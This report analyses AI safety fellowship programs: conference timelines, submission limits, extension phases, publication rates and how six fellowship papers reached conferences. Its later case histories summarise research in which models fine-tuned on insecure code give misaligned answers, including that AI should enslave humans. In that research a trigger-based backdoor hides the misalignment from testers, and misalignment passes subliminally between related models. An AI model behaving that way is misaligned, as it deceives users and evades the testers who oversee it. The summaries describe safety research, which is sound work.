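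Another possibility is FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which covers the social effects of computing. It has changed its review process for 2027 so that authors revise the paper while they answer reviewers, as Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*. This could suit governance papers, where authors can often address a criticism by rewriting an argument instead of running another week of computing. However, they will need time for rewriting after the program ends.

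### How much time AI tools save

Fellows now do much of their coding with AI agents and may hope to finish a twelve-week project in six. In a note to experienced authors in its 2027 call, ICLR suggests that they can perhaps complete the kind of project they submitted five years ago in half the time, but this is an aside rather than a measurement. Halving only the 240 hours of experiments in the illustration would save three full-time weeks, and the project would fit into MATS's ten-week program with a week to spare.

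Some parts of a project don't get much shorter when an agent writes the code. A long training run takes just as long, and a mentor who meets a fellow weekly still gives about ten rounds of advice in ten weeks. The fellow also has to check the agent's work, because an unnoticed mistake can waste as many weeks in an experiment that took an afternoon to build as in one that took a month.

Conferences have also begun to expect more. In the same note, posted in July 2026, ICLR asks experienced authors for "slow science" and their most complete work. It tells newcomers that a typical ICLR paper takes significantly more work than any current AI agent can do autonomously, and advises them to keep working if they are unsure whether their paper is ready. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has since described a more dramatic change in its field, writing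 that AI tools make it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand those problems.

AI tools may help theory fellows most, provided they already have a precise statement to prove. It is less clear how much the tools help with choosing the right definitions. ICLR's organisers think current systems are bad at choosing good research questions, and mentors are supposed to supply that judgement.

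Everyone else has the same tools. By STOC's count, ICLR received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. A fellow who saves three weeks competes with many others who have done the same, so the time is probably better spent on more models and stronger baselines than on submitting early.

AI feedback before submission affects the schedule more directly. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) announced in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that ICLR authors could get free comments from the tool between 11 and 18 September. When ICML offered the tool earlier in the year, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said it led them to run new experiments. Among those with theoretical results, 35.4% said it found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These figures are self-reported, and authors who found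 the tool useless may have been less likely to respond.

A fellow who wants such feedback needs a readable draft one to two weeks before the deadline. For a LASR team in summer 2026, that meant week 8 or 9 of the program, six and a half to seven and a half weeks after choosing the project. Most fellows can instead ask a model for comments at any time, but they still need to leave time for new experiments.

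### New rules that affect first-time authors

Conferences have limited how many papers people can submit because they receive so many. Under ICLR's 2027 rules, each person may be on only one submission that has no author qualified to review for the conference. To qualify, an author must have had a paper accepted at one of a list of major venues. Organisers desk-reject submissions over the limit, meaning they reject them without review, and choose at random which ones to drop. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, has adopted the same limit for 2027 and specifies that a qualifying conference paper must come from the main track, not a workshop.

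For most fellows at MATS, LASR Labs or Anthropic, the limit should make no difference, because an experienced mentor is usually a co-author and usually qualifies. It is more likely to matter at AI Safety Camp, where a project lead may have little more experience than the team, and for some SPAR projects with junior mentors. It could also affect a fellow whose mentor is senior in policy or biosecurity but has never published in machine learning. ICLR acknowledges this disadvantage for established researchers from other fields. It also warns against getting around the limit by adding a qualified researcher who did none of the work, and says it is watching for this.

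ICLR defends the limit with data from its 2026 conference. About 20% of submissions had no author on the program committee. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers that had one. A paper in this group therefore seems to have had around 40% of the usual chance of acceptance. Some of this gap reflects careless, AI-written submissions, so not all of it is a penalty for being new. ICLR adds that many of the papers in this group were excellent.

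Having a qualified mentor also brings an obligation to review. At least one qualified author of each ICLR paper must review three other submissions, and anyone with three or more papers must review six. A mentor whose four fellows each submit a paper therefore takes on six reviews that autumn. If the mentor neglects them, ICLR may reject the fellows' papers. ICML had a similar rule in 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of the total, because reviewers among their authors had broken the rules on using language models. A fellow could lose a year's best chance at publication because of a co-author's reviewing. ICML has since released its 2027 call with new review policies, which Huang, Mairal and colleagues introduce in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, so fellows from the autumn cohort will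 need to read them before January.

Authors may use AI for their own papers, but increasingly have to say how. ICLR requires a statement on AI use, which doesn't count towards the page limit. FAccT banned AI-generated text for 2026 and now allows it with disclosure, as long as human authors take full responsibility. To enforce its previous rules, ICLR (2026) looked for citations of papers that don't exist. A fellow who drafts the related-work section with a model just before the deadline risks including some. A TMLR editor offered to discuss ten papers headed for desk rejection with their authors, most of whom couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own work.

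A hasty submission to ICLR also leaves a public record, because ICLR publishes every paper it receives, including rejected and withdrawn ones, and adds the authors' names once review is over. For someone applying for a first research job, a weak public paper may be worse than waiting four months for ICML.

Teams can most easily miss a deadline through an administrative mistake. All authors need a profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, and ICLR doesn't let anyone join the author list after the abstract deadline. Approval of a new profile can take two weeks for someone without an institutional email address. Many fellows have just left a university or a job, so they should register in the first week of the program.

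## What does an extension phase add, and does it lead to more papers?

An extension phase gives fellows additional months of pay, computing and advice after the main program ends. At MATS, where cohorts finish several weeks before a main conference deadline, fellows often write the paper during the extension. Fellows who took an extension have published more often than others in their cohort, by about 20 percentage points on average. The extra time probably accounts for some of that difference. But MATS offers extensions to fellows whose research is going well, and many of them might have published anyway.

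### How a MATS extension works

Fellows apply for the extension at the end of the main program. In early 2026, MATS based its decisions on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the program's milestones. Successful applicants start about two weeks after the main program ends and stay for six or twelve months.

MATS pays fellows in the extension $7,680 a month, compared with $6,400 in the winter 2027 main program. It also continues to pay for computing and arranges money for housing. Fellows can work in Berkeley, London or Washington, or remotely if their mentor agrees. Mentors usually give them less time than in the main program, and MATS holds the fellows themselves accountable for their research progress.

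For a conference paper, the main benefit of an extension is that the fellow is still in the program when the reviews arrive. For the autumn 2026 cohort, which ended on 4 December, a six-month extension would run from around 18 December, five weeks before ICML's deadline, until mid-June. The fellow could use the program's computing budget to run the experiments that reviewers ask for, and would get the decision on 3 May. If ICML rejected the paper and NeurIPS kept its usual deadline, the fellow could resubmit to NeurIPS within days.

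Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, more than twice the 480 in a twelve-week program. Many fellows should be able to finish one paper in that time and start another project. MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of fellows' total time in the program, which is roughly what we would expect if three quarters of them stayed for six months. For most fellows, MATS is therefore a nine-month program with a decision after three months about whether to continue.

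### From four months to a year

MATS numbers its cohorts, so the fourth cohort's main program is 4.0 and its extension is 4.1. The early extensions were shorter and harder to get.

| | Cohort 4 | Cohort 5 | 2026 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main program | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 | Three a year from 2026 |
| Length of extension | Just under four months | Just under four months | 6 or 12 months |
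| Fellows in main program | 60 | 63 | About 120 offers in summer 2026 |
| Applied to extend | 33 | 50 | Not stated |
| Accepted | 25 | 36 | About 80% of applicants |
| Source of money | Usually an outside grant | Usually an outside grant | MATS |

Rocket, Gil and colleagues gave the figure of 25 for cohort 4 while that extension was still running. MATS later reported 26.

The change in funding probably matters as much as the change in length. For cohorts 4 and 5, MATS considered whether a fellow had already secured a grant, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, which both supported AI safety work. It treated the grant as an independent opinion on the research. Fellows had to persuade a mentor, MATS's graders and usually a funder while finishing the main program. MATS now finds the money, so fellows can spend those weeks on research. This also makes the extended group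 less strictly selected than before, which affects any comparison of publication rates.

In January 2026, MATS estimated that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension. In its May call, MATS wrote that over 80% of fellows receive an extension, but in its August call it gave that figure as a share of fellows who apply for one. If MATS accepts 80% of those who apply, about 94% of fellows would have to apply for 75% of the cohort to continue. That is possible, since the terms are much better than in early 2024, when 79% applied. But for over 80% of all fellows to receive an extension, practically everyone would have to apply, so the August wording is safer.

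MATS has created a separate Residency for research that needs longer than a year. It lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. Residents pursue their own agenda and earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year, with a progress review about every twelve weeks. A theory fellow who spent a whole program looking for the right definitions may be better suited to the Residency than to another six months aimed at a conference deadline. But it is also open to outside researchers, so fellows can't count on a place.

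### Extensions at Pivotal and SPAR

Pivotal's main program lasts nine weeks, and its extension can last up to six months, nearly three times as long. Pivotal offers funding, mentorship and workspace for strong projects and reports accepting about 90% in its last cohort. It now considers extensions a substantial part of the fellowship.

The figure for an earlier cohort was 70%, but sources differ on what it was a percentage of. Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*, a listing for students, gives it as the share of extension applicants who received funding, while Pivotal Research's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* gives it as a share of all recent fellows. Both can be right only if every fellow applied. Pivotal has clearly made extensions common, but the rise from 70% to 90% may partly reflect a change in what it was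 counting.

SPAR has a looser arrangement. It mentions options for extension after its three months, and many mentors and fellows keep working together. Mentors often invite fellows back for other projects or hire them. This costs the program little and suits people who fit research around a job or degree. But it depends heavily on the mentor's goodwill, and a fellow who has never received a stipend has no paid time to finish the paper.

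### What fellows did in the 2024 extension

A detailed MATS retrospective, written mainly by Henning Bartsch, describes the 5.1 extension. The 36 fellows could start on 1 April 2024 and had until 25 July. According to MATS, about 45% worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI, another 45% remotely, and the rest in Berkeley. London was popular partly because fellows could get a visa for up to six months of independent research there, whereas the United States typically limited foreign visitors to three months.

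Almost all of these fellows wanted to continue their research. They felt they had built momentum in the ten weeks of the main program but were still far from publishable results. During the extension they finished experiments and turned them into papers, with fewer talks and social events to attend. One fellow, Sara Price, called it "actually the most valuable part of MATS", because she had time to explore independently and work with people from other streams.

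Conference deadlines gave the extension most of its structure. The NeurIPS deadline was 22 May, seven weeks after the extension began, and the deadline for an ICML workshop on interpretability was a week later. Counting from January, fellows had 19 weeks to prepare a NeurIPS paper, nearly twice the length of the main program.

Fellows also found the freedom difficult. All worked full-time and nobody dropped out, but some lost motivation or felt isolated. About a third achieved less than they had planned, a third met their goals and a third exceeded them. Former fellows advised future fellows to prepare for much less contact with their mentor and to look for collaborators early.

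Research managers became more useful as mentors withdrew, although some junior fellows weren't sure what to ask the managers for. MATS concluded that many fellows would benefit from milestones tied to conference deadlines. It also reported that some new fellows were extending an earlier fellow's work without having been in touch with them, and that an introduction could have saved the new fellows several weeks.

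MATS based its conclusions on two small surveys, interviews and staff discussions. Sixteen fellows answered the survey at the end of the extension. Most of them were in London, so remote fellows, who may have been the most isolated, were underrepresented. Eighteen answered a follow-up about five months later, when 61% were working full-time on AI safety and three were unemployed. One fellow had co-founded an organisation, Decode Research. Many had hoped to join a leading AI company's safety team, but MATS found no clear case of one who did.

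### Did 43% or 57% publish a peer-reviewed paper?

About 75% of the extended fellows published their research, whether as a paper, a forum post or code. MATS gives two incompatible accounts of how many had a peer-reviewed paper. According to the summary of its retrospective, 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, but according to the main text, around 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper.

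| Meaning of the 57% | Share of all extended fellows | Approximate number out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 57% of the 75% who published | 43% | 15 |
| 57% of everyone | 57% | 20 or 21 |

The career percentages fit the 18 replies to the follow-up survey (61%, for example, is 11 people). But 75% of 18 isn't a whole number of fellows, while 75% of 16 or 36 is. MATS may have rounded, or it may have counted publications from another source. Since it doesn't give the raw numbers, the figure is best given as a range of 43% to 57%.

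Neither version separates workshop papers from main-conference papers. The count also stops in early December 2024, after NeurIPS had decided on papers submitted in May but before ICLR had decided on those submitted in the autumn, so the final share was probably higher.

More importantly, the retrospective covers only people who got an extension. We can't tell from it how many would have published without one.

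### How extended fellows compare with the rest of their cohort

*Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of the May 2026 analysis of MATS's selection data, provides the missing comparison using a tracker of alumni publications. The analysis is unsigned and isn't on MATS's website, though it relies on application records and mentor ratings that presumably came from MATS. It also contains small inconsistencies, such as listing 12 published fellows in cohort 9 in one place and 13 in another. The totals are still useful as long as no conclusion depends on one or two people.

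The table shows how many fellows had at least one publication.

| Cohort | Main program only | Extended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 22 points |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 points |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 10 points |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 15 points |
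| 9 (winter 2026) | 12 of 87 (14%) | No separate figure | – |

The extended fellows did better in all four cohorts that allow a comparison. The groups are small, though, and chance could easily produce the differences in cohorts 7 and 8. The difference in cohort 6 is much harder to attribute to chance, and its extended fellows also had a median of three publications each, compared with one for the others. In cohort 7, the median was two for both groups.

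These are fellows with any publication in the tracker, which doesn't distinguish preprints from main-conference papers. We also can't tell whether a paper came from the MATS project. Someone who left after the main program and published unrelated work during a PhD may count the same as someone who spent six months finishing their MATS project.

The tracker also assigns each person to their latest cohort, so a fellow who did the 5.1 extension and returned for cohort 7 would appear under cohort 7. This may be why the tracker lists only 25 fellows for the 5.1 extension when MATS accepted 36. If the fellows who returned were unusually productive, or unusually slow to publish, the 76% for the 5.1 extension group would be misleading.

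### Does the extension cause the difference?

The extension may help people publish, MATS may choose people who would have published anyway, or some fellows may have had more time to publish. The table gives more evidence about the last explanation than about the other two.

Elapsed time can't explain why extended fellows in cohort 6 did better than the cohort's other fellows, since they all started at the same time. But it does explain much of the variation between cohorts. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* estimates that cohort 6 had had about two years to publish and cohort 9 about six months, and attributes the falling rates largely to this difference. The six-month estimate is too high, since cohort 9 began in January and the analysis dates from 10 May. Cohort 9's extension had barely started by then, so its 87 fellows in the "main program only" column include many who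 would go on to extend.

This makes it risky to combine the cohorts. Across all five, 40% of main-program-only fellows have published, compared with 75% of extended fellows, a difference of 35 points. Cohort 9 had only just finished, and including it accounts for more than half of that apparent advantage. Without it, the main-program-only figure rises to 59% and the difference shrinks to 15 points.

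Selection is harder to rule out. Mentors endorse fellows at the end of the main program, when they have seen whether the experiments worked. Fellows also select themselves. Those who are excited about a result apply to continue, while those who have lost faith in their project may take a job instead, and probably wouldn't have written the paper even with an extension. In cohort 5, 13 of the 63 fellows didn't apply and 14 applied but weren't accepted. The tracker puts both in the same group.

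Some evidence suggests that MATS's formal scoring does not explain the 20-point difference between the groups. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans, one of the milestones, with whether those fellows later published. The rank correlations were +0.08 in cohort 7, −0.03 in cohort 8 and +0.04 in cohort 9, where 0 means that fellows with higher scores were no more likely to publish.

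Mentors' endorsements could predict publication, because mentors can consider results that come after the research plan. None of the analyses shows how well endorsements predict publication, and this is probably the most useful number MATS could add.

Selection for the extension has also changed, with extended fellows making up 44% of cohort 6, 63% of cohort 7 and 78% of cohort 8 in the tracker. When fewer than half continue, the extended group may consist mainly of people with promising projects. As more continue, that group becomes more typical of the cohort, while those who leave become more unusual, since they may have failed to get an endorsement or had an excellent job offer. A 15-point difference in cohort 8 therefore doesn't mean what the same difference would have meant in cohort 6.

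There are still good reasons to think the extension itself helps. The fellows in 5.1 reported being far from publishable results after ten weeks, and an extension also covers the deadlines and reviews that come after the main program. But 62% of the cohort 6 fellows who left after the main program published something, so an extension is not necessary for publication. It may affect how good the paper is and how soon it appears.

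If the extension caused the entire 20-point difference, MATS would gain one more published fellow for every five extensions. At the current stipend, five six-month extensions cost about $230,000, not counting computing and office space. If half of the difference is due to selection, the cost per additional published fellow doubles. This measure is crude because the extension may also help fellows who would have published anyway write more or better papers, and it is also meant to help people find jobs.

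Comparing whole cohorts doesn't help much either. The extended share rose by 34 points between cohorts 6 and 8, but even if an extension raised the publication rate by 20 points, the whole cohort's rate would have risen by only about seven. Cohort 8 also had a year less to publish, which is easily enough to hide a change of that size.

### Can application data predict who publishes?

If MATS could predict publication from what it knew before the program, it could check whether fellows in the extension phase were already more likely to publish. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* includes a model that predicts publication from applicants' education, coding scores and research background, with reviewers' scores added for cohorts 8 and 9. It measures the model's accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly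 chosen fellow who published than to a randomly chosen fellow who didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

The AUC was between 0.72 and 0.78 in the four cohorts, so the model put about three out of four such pairs in the right order. The model was tested on the same people used to build it, which makes it look more accurate than it would be on new applicants. The samples were also very small. For cohort 8, with 21 fellows, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56, barely better than chance, to 0.97, nearly perfect.

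In cohorts 8 and 9, the strongest predictor of publishing was the reviewers' score for an applicant's existing publication record. If applicants with stronger records were also more likely to get an extension, part of the difference in publishing between participants with and without extensions existed before the program began.

We can't tell from the model whether that happened, because it leaves out the extended fellows. Its samples of 42, 26, 21 and 87 fellows match the main-program-only groups, except that one person is missing from cohort 7. Adding the extended fellows would be an easy improvement. If they still published more than other fellows with similar applications, the case for a real effect would be stronger. It wouldn't be conclusive, because *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application data only weakly predict mentors' later ratings, so two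 fellows with similar applications may look very different to their mentor by week twelve.

### What comparison would isolate the effect?

The best test would be for MATS to choose at random among applicants it was equally willing to extend, then count both groups' papers at the same point, perhaps 18 months after the main program began. It would need to record which papers came from the original project and which were new, since extended fellows have time for both. It should also count main-conference papers separately, because an extension might turn a preprint into a conference paper without changing how many people publish something.

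To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80%, MATS would need about 80 people in each group. If it turns down around 20 applicants per cohort, it could reach a comparison group of that size in four cohorts, or a little over a year at three cohorts a year. However, a lottery would refuse extensions to some people MATS would otherwise have accepted, which might hurt their careers.

MATS could avoid this by drawing lots for the length of the extension instead. Everyone accepted would get six months, and a random half of those who wanted twelve would get twelve. This would show whether doubling the extension is worth the money, but not what the first six months achieve.

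If MATS has kept its milestone scores, it could also do without a lottery and compare applicants who scored just above the acceptance cutoff with those who scored just below it. The scores seem noisy enough that the two groups should be very similar. But mentors' endorsements also affect the decision, so the comparison would have to be limited to fellows whose mentors were about equally enthusiastic.

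### What mentors thought fellows could achieve

At the end of the winter 2023–24 main program, mentors assessed 56 MATS fellows and judged that 77% of them (about 43) could achieve a first-author paper at a top conference. By May 2026, the tracker listed at least one publication for 33 of 51 fellows (65%) from that cohort, including those who took the extension. This share is lower even though it counts any publication and any author position.

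Fewer fellows have published anything than mentors considered capable of a first-author paper at a top conference, which may make the mentors look too optimistic. The tracker is missing 12 of the cohort's 63 fellows, but this would be true even if all 12 had published, since the total would then be 45 of 63 (71%).

However, the mentors were judging ability, while the tracker records what fellows went on to do. A fellow who could write such a paper might take an engineering job, move into policy or join a company that keeps its research private. "Could achieve" also doesn't specify how likely success must be, so one mentor may have said yes to anyone with a one-in-three chance, while another wanted to be nearly certain. Mentors may be generous about people they chose and trained themselves, but the tracker can't show this, because some fellows who could have published may never have tried.

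A proper check would count first-author papers at main conferences among the same 56 people. The nearest available figure comes from a voluntary 2025 alumni survey reported in *Where do MATS alumni go?*. Seven of the ten respondents from cohort 5 reported a paper at a top conference. That is close to the mentors' 77%, but ten people who chose to reply are a poor guide to the other 53, and the results don't show how many of the seven were first authors.

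## What route did individual projects take from cohort to conference?

In most of the cases below, the fellows had a preprint within six months of starting. Getting the paper into a main conference took another five to fourteen months. All six papers became well known in AI safety and five reached a leading conference, so they illustrate what a short project can lead to but can't be used to estimate how often that happens. None comes from SPAR or Pivotal.

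| Paper | Program | Preprint | Workshop | Main conference | Months from start to preprint | Months from preprint to conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning | AI Safety Camp, 2021 | May 2021 | ICML, July 2021 | ICML, July 2022 (spotlight) | At most 5 | 14 |
| Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models | MATS, cohort not stated | Sept 2023 | – | ICLR, May 2024 | Unknown | 8 |
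| Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition | MATS, summer 2023 | Dec 2023 | – | ACL, Aug 2024 (award) | About 5–6 | 8 |
| A is for Absorption | LASR Labs, July–Sept 2024 | Late Sept 2024 | NeurIPS, Dec 2024 | NeurIPS, Dec 2025 (oral) | Just under 3 | 14 |
| Emergent Misalignment | MATS, Jan–March 2025 | Feb 2025 | – | ICML, July 2025 (oral) | Under 2 | 5 |
| Subliminal Learning | Anthropic Fellows, from March 2025 | July 2025 | – | None named by Anthropic | About 4 | – |

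The dates on program websites can be unreliable. In its list of research from the winter 2025 cohort, MATS dates *Emergent Misalignment* and at least eight other papers to 7 May 2026, which is probably the day somebody updated the records.

### Part-time work on an existing question

The oldest of these projects began at AI Safety Camp's online edition in 2021. Alignment researchers had worried for some time that an AI system might keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) set out to produce the first clear examples of this using reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect a reward.

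Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right. When the team then moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right. The team also trained agents with the coin placed randomly on 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and the higher the share, the less often the agents ran past the coin.

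Two other experiments used mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept heading there when the cheese was somewhere else. Another had learned to fetch a yellow gem, and given a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, it nearly always went for the star. In the last experiment, an agent earned its reward by opening chests with keys. It had trained where keys were scarce, and when they were plentiful it went out of its way to collect them all, including ones it had no use for.

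A part-time team could manage this because much of the preparation already existed. Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett had suggested two of the four experiments on the AI Alignment Forum in 2019. The games came from a public benchmark called Procgen, and the team adapted its training code from another researcher's. Each training run needed about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Hubinger and Rohin Shah, another established alignment researcher, also gave feedback throughout, and Max Chiswick, one of the camp's organisers, helped adapt the code.

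The preprint appeared in May 2021. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented the results to forum readers on 23 June (jbkjr is Koch's username), and an ICML workshop included the work as a poster in July. The final version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), appeared at the main ICML conference a year later as a spotlight, which meant a short talk. By then the authors had renamed the phenomenon. David Krueger, an academic, had joined them, and James Le, one of the preprint's authors, was no longer listed.

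I suspect the team submitted the paper to NeurIPS and was rejected during the fourteen months between the preprint and ICML. The preprint appeared around the 2021 NeurIPS deadline and has a "Broader Impact" statement, which NeurIPS had introduced the year before.

Other camp projects have taken as little as eleven months or as long as nearly four years to reach a conference. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a theoretical paper about agents whose surroundings can predict their behaviour, started at the first camp in early 2018 and reached NeurIPS in December 2021. At the ninth camp, which began in January 2024, Domenic Rosati's team worked on protecting language models against harmful fine-tuning. The team had a preprint in May and a NeurIPS paper that December.

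### What a year of revision added

The LASR paper came out of LASR Labs' summer 2024 program, which ran from 1 July to 20 September, including a week for choosing projects. Joseph Bloom of Decode Research supervised the team that chose to study sparse autoencoders, and the team posted its preprint within days of the program's end.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to make sense of a large one. It converts the activity inside a language model into a long list of signals, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable thing, such as "this text is about mathematics", so that they can tell what the model is representing from which latents are active.

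The team tested this hope on which letter a word begins with, a question with an undisputed answer. Many SAEs have a latent that seems to mean "starts with E". It fires on most such words but misses some, apparently at random. On "elephant", for example, a latent for elephants may fire instead and also carry the first-letter information. *A is for Absorption* (2024) introduced the name "feature absorption" for this. It happens because SAE training favors having few latents active, so it favors one latent that carries both pieces of information over two separate ones.

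To measure absorption, the team first trained a linear probe to recognise first letters from the model's activity. They looked for words that the probe got right and the letter's own latents missed, then estimated how much the model's spelling depended on each of the other latents. If one latent clearly mattered most and pointed at least slightly in the same direction as the probe, the word counted as absorbed:

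absorption rate = number of absorbed words ÷ number of words the probe classified correctly

The team chose its thresholds by inspecting the data. It expects the measured rate to be too low because the rate omits some cases, such as those where several latents are jointly responsible or the main latent fires weakly. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates, so changing the size or sparsity does not eliminate the problem.

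This matters for safety because researchers have no ground-truth labels for deception. If a latent that seems to mean "the model is deceiving the user" doesn't activate, a researcher can't tell whether the model is being honest or another latent is representing the deception instead.

The first version used more than 200 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind had published. The paper describing Gemma Scope is dated August 2024, in the middle of the eleven-week program. Because the fellows didn't have to train the SAEs themselves, they could spend their time on the test.

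In their forum summary of *A is for Absorption*, the team acknowledged that their evidence came from one language model, one type of SAE and one task. They hoped to reproduce the effect in toy models, artificial examples small enough for researchers to control every feature. The later version includes those toy models and also reports absorption in SAEs that the team trained themselves. These SAEs were of two types and covered two more language models, but limited computing power meant the team could train only a few. The workshop abstract had only suggested that the problem was fundamental, but the final abstract reports a demonstration that optimising for sparsity causes absorption whenever one feature is a special case of another.

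One of the additions answers a question from the comments. A reader asked how the "starts with S" latent could "know" to stay silent on "snake". Bloom replied that he didn't know, but guessed that it was because an SAE's encoder, which detects features, is separate from its decoder, which writes them back. The encoder could therefore learn to detect "starts with S, except snake" while the decoder still wrote plain "starts with S". He was sorry that the team had not got to this during the project. In the later version's toy models, absorption does leave a mismatch between encoder and decoder.

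The team still had no fix. They had wanted to try meta-SAEs, which break latents down into smaller parts, but ran out of time. The final version still lists meta-SAEs as future work.

*A Is for Absorption*, by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, was accepted to a NeurIPS workshop on interpretable AI in 2024. They presented it as a talk at the main NeurIPS conference on 4 December 2025, seventeen months after the program began. The conference deadline was in May, so they had nearly eight months after leaving LASR Labs to improve the paper. In October 2024 the project had a preprint and perhaps a workshop acceptance, but it later became one of the most successful papers any of these programs has produced.

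### Writing up after the main program

Nina Panickssery joined MATS in summer 2023, with Hubinger as her mentor. Her project was contrastive activation addition, a way to change a language model's behaviour without retraining it. The method uses pairs of prompts that are identical except for the answer at the end, which shows a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the first prompt but not in the second. Researchers subtract the model's internal activity on the second prompt from its activity on the first, then average the differences over many pairs to get a direction that corresponds to the behaviour. They can add this direction to the model's activity while it writes to get more sycophancy, or subtract it to get less. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* tested the method on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal.

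Meta released Llama 2, the open model Panickssery used, on 18 July 2023, after the cohort had begun. She posted results on LessWrong before the end of the month and published more posts in August. By posting before writing a full paper, she could get criticism while she still had a mentor and an office. The systematic tests and the paper took longer and came later, in the months when MATS runs its extension. The preprint came out in December, with five co-authors.

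The paper went to the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing, in August 2024. According to MATS, it won an Outstanding Paper Award. Fellows who work on language models can easily overlook ACL if they plan only around NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Most ACL submissions go through a shared reviewing system with several deadlines a year, which suits projects that finish at an awkward time.

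Hoagy Cunningham's MATS paper also went from preprint to conference in about eight months. Cunningham and four co-authors helped establish the method that the LASR team later criticised. They trained sparse autoencoders on small language models, the smallest with 70 million parameters, and found that the resulting features were easier to interpret than those from other methods. They also used the autoencoders to locate the features behind a model's ability to work out which person in a sentence receives something. The preprint appeared on 15 September 2023, two weeks before the ICLR deadline, and ICLR accepted it for its May 2024 meeting.

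These two papers are old, and Llama 2 is not a frontier model by 2026 standards. Even at the time, neither project depended on access to the best models.

### Joining research already under way

*Emergent Misalignment* took the shortest route of the six, apparently because ICML's submission deadline, 30 January, fell only a few weeks after the cohort started. MATS lists the paper under winter 2025, a ten-week program from January to March, and names Daniel Tan as the fellow. The preprint appeared in late February, and ICML accepted the paper for its July conference.

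Hardly anyone could choose a question, run the experiments and write a main-conference paper in that time. Much of the research was probably under way before the program began. Tan was one of eight authors. The last author, Owain Evans, is an established researcher and MATS mentor who leads the research nonprofit Truthful AI.

In the experiment, the authors fine-tuned models, or trained finished models further, on examples where an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the models questions that had nothing to do with code. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The original model did not do this.

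Much of the paper consists of controls that a reviewer would ask for. When the user in the training examples requested insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, so the bad code alone can't explain it. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only after a particular trigger. Its misalignment appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have missed it. The paper leaves the cause of the effect largely unexplained. *Nature* published a later version in January 2026.

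Joining such a project helps a fellow who wants a conference paper, because the question has already held up to some scrutiny and experienced co-authors know how to answer reviewers. But the fellow may have had little say in the idea. A mentor deciding whether to hire the fellow would learn less from the resulting paper than from one the fellow had led.

*Subliminal Learning* came from Anthropic's first cohort and falls somewhere in between. Its joint first authors, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, were fellows. Their six co-authors included Evans again, as well as researchers from Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center. The preprint appeared in July 2025, about four months into the pilot.

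In "Subliminal Learning", a "teacher" model was given a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and wrote lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. The numbers contained no reference to owls, and strict filtering did not stop the effect. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The effect disappeared if the two came from different base models, which suggests that only a closely related model picks up the patterns that carry the trait. AI developers often train models on text from other models, so the finding had practical consequences whether or not a conference had accepted the paper. Anthropic lists the paper among the fellowship's published work without mentioning a venue.

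### How much of each paper came from fellows

A program can list a paper as its own whether fellows wrote nearly all of it or one fellow joined a large team. For the winter 2025 cohort, MATS makes it easy to check which is true of a given paper, because it names the fellows separately from the full author list.

| Paper from the winter 2025 cohort | Fellows | All authors |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Obfuscation | 1 | 2 |
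| Ctrl-Z | 4 | 8 |
| Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful | 2 | 6 |
| Emergent Misalignment | 1 | 8 |

Fellows' share of a paper's author list is a poor measure of their share of the work, since one fellow may have run most of the experiments and a senior author may have only commented on drafts. But a project like *RL-Obfuscation*, with one fellow and one other author, is closer to what most applicants imagine when they read about a program's papers.

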